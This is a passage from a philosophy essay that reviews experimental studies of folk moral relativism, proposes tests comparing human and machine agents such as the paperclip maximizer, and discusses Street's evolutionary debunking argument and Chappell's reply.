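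The researchers varied only who the second judge was. Some students read about Sam, an ordinary student at their own college. Others read about a Mamilon, a member of an invented Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture. The rest read about a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose species mainly wants to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Students agreed less strongly that one of the judges had to be wrong when the second judge was a Mamilon rather than Sam, and less strongly still when it was a Pentar.

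The same pattern was weaker among 151 students in Singapore, where the identity of the judge accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings, compared with 16% in New York. The researchers also showed all three judges to each of 61 students at the College of Charleston, because people often stop making a distinction when they notice it and consider it a bias. These students still distinguished between the judges, so they apparently thought the distinction was justified.

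Other researchers have replicated the result. Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, repeated 40 experimental philosophy studies and found the original effect about 70% of the time. FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this study among their successful replications. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, later repeated one of the experiments with 615 American adults. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, on average, that at least one judge must be wrong.

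| Who thinks the crime is permissible | Baruch College | College of Charleston | Sousa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fellow student or other American | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| A Mamilon | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| A Pentar | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The ratings fall in all three columns, but in the last one they stay above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The American adults were less sure about the Pentar than about the student, but on average they still leaned slightly towards saying that somebody was wrong.

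### What the experiments measured

These findings are about moral disagreement. Nobody asked the participants whether pentagons are worth wanting, or whether a Pentar is irrational to want them. The Pentar doesn't commit the crime and only gives an opinion about what a human did. In the full description, the Pentars are also "extraordinarily rational and efficient" in pursuing their goal, so the description would be unsuitable for testing whether people think the goal itself is irrational.

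Someone could think that a Pentar's moral opinion is not mistaken and still think that filling the universe with pentagons is a ridiculous thing to want. One of the experiments suggests that people do separate questions of this kind. Sarkissian and colleagues told 90 students at Duke University about a classmate and a Mamilon who disagree. Some students read about disagreements over whether a robbery and a broken promise were wrong, and the rest read about disagreements over plain facts, such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse. Some of those who read the moral cases rated whether at least one of the two beliefs must be incorrect, with an average of 2.9. Others rated whether at least one of the two people must lack a good reason for the belief, with an average of 4.4. So people were fairly willing to say that neither belief was false, but less willing to say that both were well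 supported. An objectivist similarly says that the grass-counter believes nothing false but has no good reason for what he does. But these students were judging reasons for beliefs, and the researchers didn't ask them about a Pentar's reasons.

Such answers also don't imply that anything goes. Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, found that in some moral conflicts people say that two speakers disagree but that neither has to be incorrect. In *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020), people who denied that a moral claim was universally true still tended to regard highly unusual positions as mistaken. A Pentar's position is unusual among humans but ordinary among Pentars, so it isn't obvious whether those people would regard it as mistaken.

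### Did people think the alien understood?

Sousa and colleagues suspected that many participants had excused the Pentar because they thought it had misunderstood the crime. An alien that has never felt pain might not realize that people don't want to be stabbed. A Mamilon might assume that the victim had agreed to be stabbed as part of a ritual. Both would then be judging a different and more innocent act.

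The researchers checked this by asking participants how far they had assumed that the second judge understood that Americans don't want to be killed or stabbed. Average agreement was 5.7 for the American, 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar. Participants who assumed the judge understood less were also less inclined to say that somebody must be wrong, but this explained only some of the effect. Average agreement that somebody must be wrong was 1.5 points lower for the Pentar than for the American, and still 1.1 points lower after adjusting for participants' assumptions.

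A further experiment described the stabbing more fully and varied the Pentar's mind. Participants chose among three answers: only the American who condemns the stabbing is correct, both judges are correct, or there is no truth of the matter.

| The Pentar | Only the American is correct | Both are correct | No truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels pain and understands that humans mind it | 74% | 6% | 19% |
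| Feels no pain but understands that humans mind it | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Feels no pain and doesn't understand that humans mind it | 48% | 34% | 18% |

Removing the alien's feelings hardly changed how many people sided with the American, but removing its understanding changed the number a great deal. We have stipulated that the paperclip maximizer is fully informed, so it understands that Bob doesn't want to die. It is therefore most like the alien in the middle row, which 70% of people thought was simply mistaken.

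But unlike the original experiment, this one didn't mention pentagons in its description of the Pentars, and that matters for the maximizer. Participants read about an alien with both feelings and understanding, with understanding alone, or with neither, but not about one that had devoted its existence to a bizarre goal. We don't know whether they would have been as firm in their judgments about an alien that understood human pain perfectly and cared only about pentagons. The middle row also obscures a small change. Among people who didn't side with the American, the most common answer moved from "no truth" to "both are correct" when the alien was described as not feeling pain, so its feelings may have made some difference.

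Both crimes also have victims. In other experiments, Sousa and colleagues found that whether people believed an act was objectively wrong depended heavily on whether they saw it as unjust. When a Mamilon killed a healthy child for being unattractive, 92% agreed with someone who called the act wrong regardless of local opinion, compared with 37% when he killed a dying child with a contagious disease. The grass-counter treats nobody unjustly, so we can't infer from these results what people would think of him.

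### Separating the agent from the fault

A better test would ask directly how irrational each agent is, and would vary the kind of agent and the kind of fault independently. This takes four cases, three of which are familiar. The fourth is a machine that feels pain and minds it equally every day of the week. It tries to avoid future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so it books an agonizing repair for next Tuesday rather than a mildly uncomfortable one on Wednesday.

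| | Pursues something worthless | Ignores its own pain on future Tuesdays |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The grass-counter | Parfit's hedonist |
| Machine | The paperclip maximizer | The Tuesday machine |

The hedonist and the Tuesday machine will both suffer, and both ignore the suffering for the same bad reason, so comparing them tests whether the kind of agent affects people's judgments. If people call the hedonist irrational but hesitate over the machine, something about machines is making them hesitate. They may doubt that a machine could be in pain, so whoever runs the test should ask about that too.

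Unlike the maximizer, the grass-counter is human, but he also enjoys himself and harms nobody. The harmless scrap-metal machine would be a fairer comparison, and fairer still if it enjoyed its work.

The grass-counter and the hedonist are both human but have different faults. Most people probably find it odder to choose agony than to count grass, and that difference can't be explained by whether the agent is human. The maximizer and the Tuesday machine allow the same comparison between two machines.

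With all four cases we can also ask whether being a machine matters more for one fault than for the other. Suppose people rate how irrational each agent is on a scale from 1 to 7, and we calculate

(grass-counter − maximizer) − (hedonist − Tuesday machine)

Suppose the grass-counter gets 3, the maximizer 2, the hedonist 6 and the Tuesday machine 5. Then each machine scores one point below its human counterpart, the result is 0, and people are simply more lenient with machines. If the Tuesday machine gets 6 instead, the result is 1. People would then be more lenient with a machine only when its fault is wanting something worthless. (These ratings are invented.)

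Bentham's Bulldog moved from the hedonist to the maximizer when he argued that a brilliant machine would recognize that its own goal was misguided. This move changes both the agent and the fault, so a reader who agrees about the hedonist but not the maximizer could be objecting to either change.

The Tuesday machine seems about as irrational as the hedonist, since its pain will be just as bad as his. If most people agree, being a machine doesn't by itself protect an agent from this criticism.

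### Why the intuition might weaken

If people do turn out to be more lenient with the maximizer, one explanation is that their intuition was only about humans. Someone who recoils from the grass-counter may only be thinking of the human life he is wasting. An objectivist could then keep her verdict on the man, but she couldn't cite the intuition as evidence that every agent has reason to avoid worthless ends. The experiments don't fit this explanation neatly. The Baruch students' average had already fallen by a full point when the judge was a Mamilon, who is human, so any boundary they drew was around people like themselves.

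People might also think the machine is outside rational criticism altogether, as a shark is. One of Sousa and colleagues' participants wrote that a being without feelings of pleasure or pain couldn't tell right from wrong. This kind of leniency doesn't count against objectivism, since Bob's death could still be terrible.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay said there is no use in discussing morality with a maximizer that endorses no moral theory. Carlsmith replied that this didn't seem very central to him, because we can imagine a maximizer that moralizes about paperclips in universal terms. The commenter partly agreed, but said that a maximizer with a moral theory would no longer seem so different from us, and that we might be able to argue with it, perhaps by asking whether it would want to be in pain. The commenter also raised the optimistic possibility that any rational agent strongly committed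 to general, universal principles would end up with a reasonable morality.

That possibility looks optimistic. A machine that thinks everyone ought to make paperclips can accept that others should melt it down for wire, and if it feels nothing, the question about pain won't trouble it. But the commenter's point still holds as an account of our reactions, because a machine that defends its goal and answers objections looks much more like someone who could be wrong.

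Or people may imagine the agent badly. The experiments support this explanation best, at least for moral disagreement, because many participants pictured an alien that didn't know what stabbing does to people. Readers of a one-line description of the maximizer may likewise picture a mindless factory robot. Their leniency would then be poor evidence about a coherent, informed agent, and an objectivist could set it aside. But she would have to be equally suspicious of harsh reactions, since people who imagine the maximizer badly may just as easily picture a villain. She would then have to rely on a general principle, such as that pain is bad whoever feels it.

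### Why it might strengthen

The maximizer could also strike people as *more* irrational than the grass-counter. Rawls stipulated that the man enjoys counting, and people have some sympathy for a happy man, however silly his hobby is, but not for the machine.

We could test this by describing the man as feeling no pleasure and the scrap-metal machine as feeling it. If people then thought better of the machine than of the man, their sympathy depended on enjoyment and had little to do with whether the agent was human. An objectivist could easily accept that result, but it would be awkward for anyone who inferred from the grass-counter case that coherence and information are enough for rationality.

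People might both withdraw their sympathy from the machine and stop treating it as open to criticism, and the two effects could cancel out. So equal ratings for the man and the machine wouldn't show that people judge them on the same grounds.

### Street's evolutionary argument

So far we have asked whether we can trust our intuitions about machines. Street doubts that realists can trust even their intuitions about humans.

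Sharon Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) begins with the influence of natural selection on what we value. Ancestors who avoided injury and cared for their children left more descendants than those who didn't, so we inherited a tendency to think that pain is bad and that our children matter. Realists, who think there are truths about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks, have to say how those truths are related to this history.

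If natural selection has no relation to truths about value, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had led us to them. If the realist says that our ancestors survived because they could detect these truths, her scientific hypothesis is weak. Caring for children helps them survive whether or not it is objectively good, so we can explain why people do it without appealing to such truths. The conclusion, as Katzke summarizes it in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, is that realism leads to moral scepticism. Street's own view avoids this problem because it holds that evolution gave us our first values and that truths about what we have reason to do depend on those values.

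Street compares the realist to someone who insists that she has won the lottery before hearing the result. There are countless coherent systems of values, and according to realism nearly all of them are false. A coherent Caligula or grass-counter would have no way of noticing his mistake. The realist thinks her own values are among the few true ones, but she can defend this only by repeating her value judgments, as Caligula could repeat his. Street concludes that if there are independent truths about value, the realist is probably as mistaken about them as the eccentrics are.

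The lottery comparison assumes that everyone means the same thing by "wrong". If the Pentars' word meant something different from ours, their system and ours could both be true, and we wouldn't need luck to be right. The students who said that neither judge had to be wrong might therefore reject the comparison. A realist can't reject it on these grounds, because she thinks that Caligula and his critics contradict each other.

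The philosopher Katia Vavova objects that Street needs a value judgment of her own. To worry that evolution has misled us, we must already think that what is good differs from what helps us reproduce. If we may rely on our moral beliefs to say so, we may also rely on them to correct evolution's influence. If we may not, we have no reason to think that it misled us. Katzke answers that Street needn't assert the difference herself, because nearly every realist accepts it, and that is enough for the argument to work against them. He admits that it fails against a realist who thinks that whatever spreads our genes is good, though few realists would want to hold that view.

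### Chappell's reply

In 2011 Chappell granted that realists must consider themselves lucky, but denied that this gives them a reason to abandon their beliefs. Someone who narrowly escaped being brainwashed, or growing up in a cult that expects the future to be unlike the past, was also lucky, and she can still trust her judgment.

Chappell also rejected the assumption that every coherent system of values is equally likely to be correct. We give every lottery ticket the same chance because we know how the draw works, but no random draw determined the truth about value. He thinks pain is overwhelmingly more likely to be bad in itself than good in itself.

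A little probability shows how much depends on this. Let "story" stand for the evolutionary account of why we believe that pain is bad. Then

P(bad | story) / P(good | story) = [P(bad) / P(good)] × [P(story | bad) / P(story | good)]

If truths about value played no part in our evolution, the story is equally likely whether pain is good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and learning the story shouldn't change anyone's odds, whether they began at even odds or at 99 to 1. The story alone therefore doesn't show that the realist has probably lost, but it doesn't support her either. Street can point out that with a different evolutionary history the realist might have begun at 1 to 99.

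Chappell accepts that he could easily have had a worse starting point. But he distinguishes being lucky that an unreliable mind got something right from being lucky to have a reliable mind, and he thinks only the first kind of luck should worry us. We shouldn't trust a broken thermometer that happens to show the right temperature, but we can trust a working one even if we picked it by luck from a box of broken ones. Chappell thinks some minds are suited to grasping value, and that people who have such minds can know that pain is bad. One reader complained that this only labels the minds that get things right, without explaining how they do it. Chappell admitted that his account was a rough sketch, and the complaint seems fair.

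Chappell also argued that Street can't easily insist on equal odds. A lottery player who thinks her own ticket is far more likely to win than any other may be perfectly coherent. Chappell can call her irrational because he thinks some starting points are objectively unreasonable. If Street says that realists ought to assign equal odds whatever their own attitudes imply, she is relying on the kind of independent truth she rejects. She can answer that she is only drawing out what follows from standards of evidence that realists already accept. But then she has to show that those standards require equal odds outside lotteries, and Chappell sees no reason to think they do.

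A paperclip maximizer could likewise give overwhelming odds to its own view. Chappell isn't troubled by such parallels, since he thinks the rival view is wrong only in its content. But his reply means that an objectivist can't end up more confident than she started, and her starting confidence may differ across the four cases. Nearly everyone is very sure that agony on a Tuesday is bad for whoever feels it, but far fewer people are that sure that wanting a few more paperclips is a mistake when nobody gets hurt.
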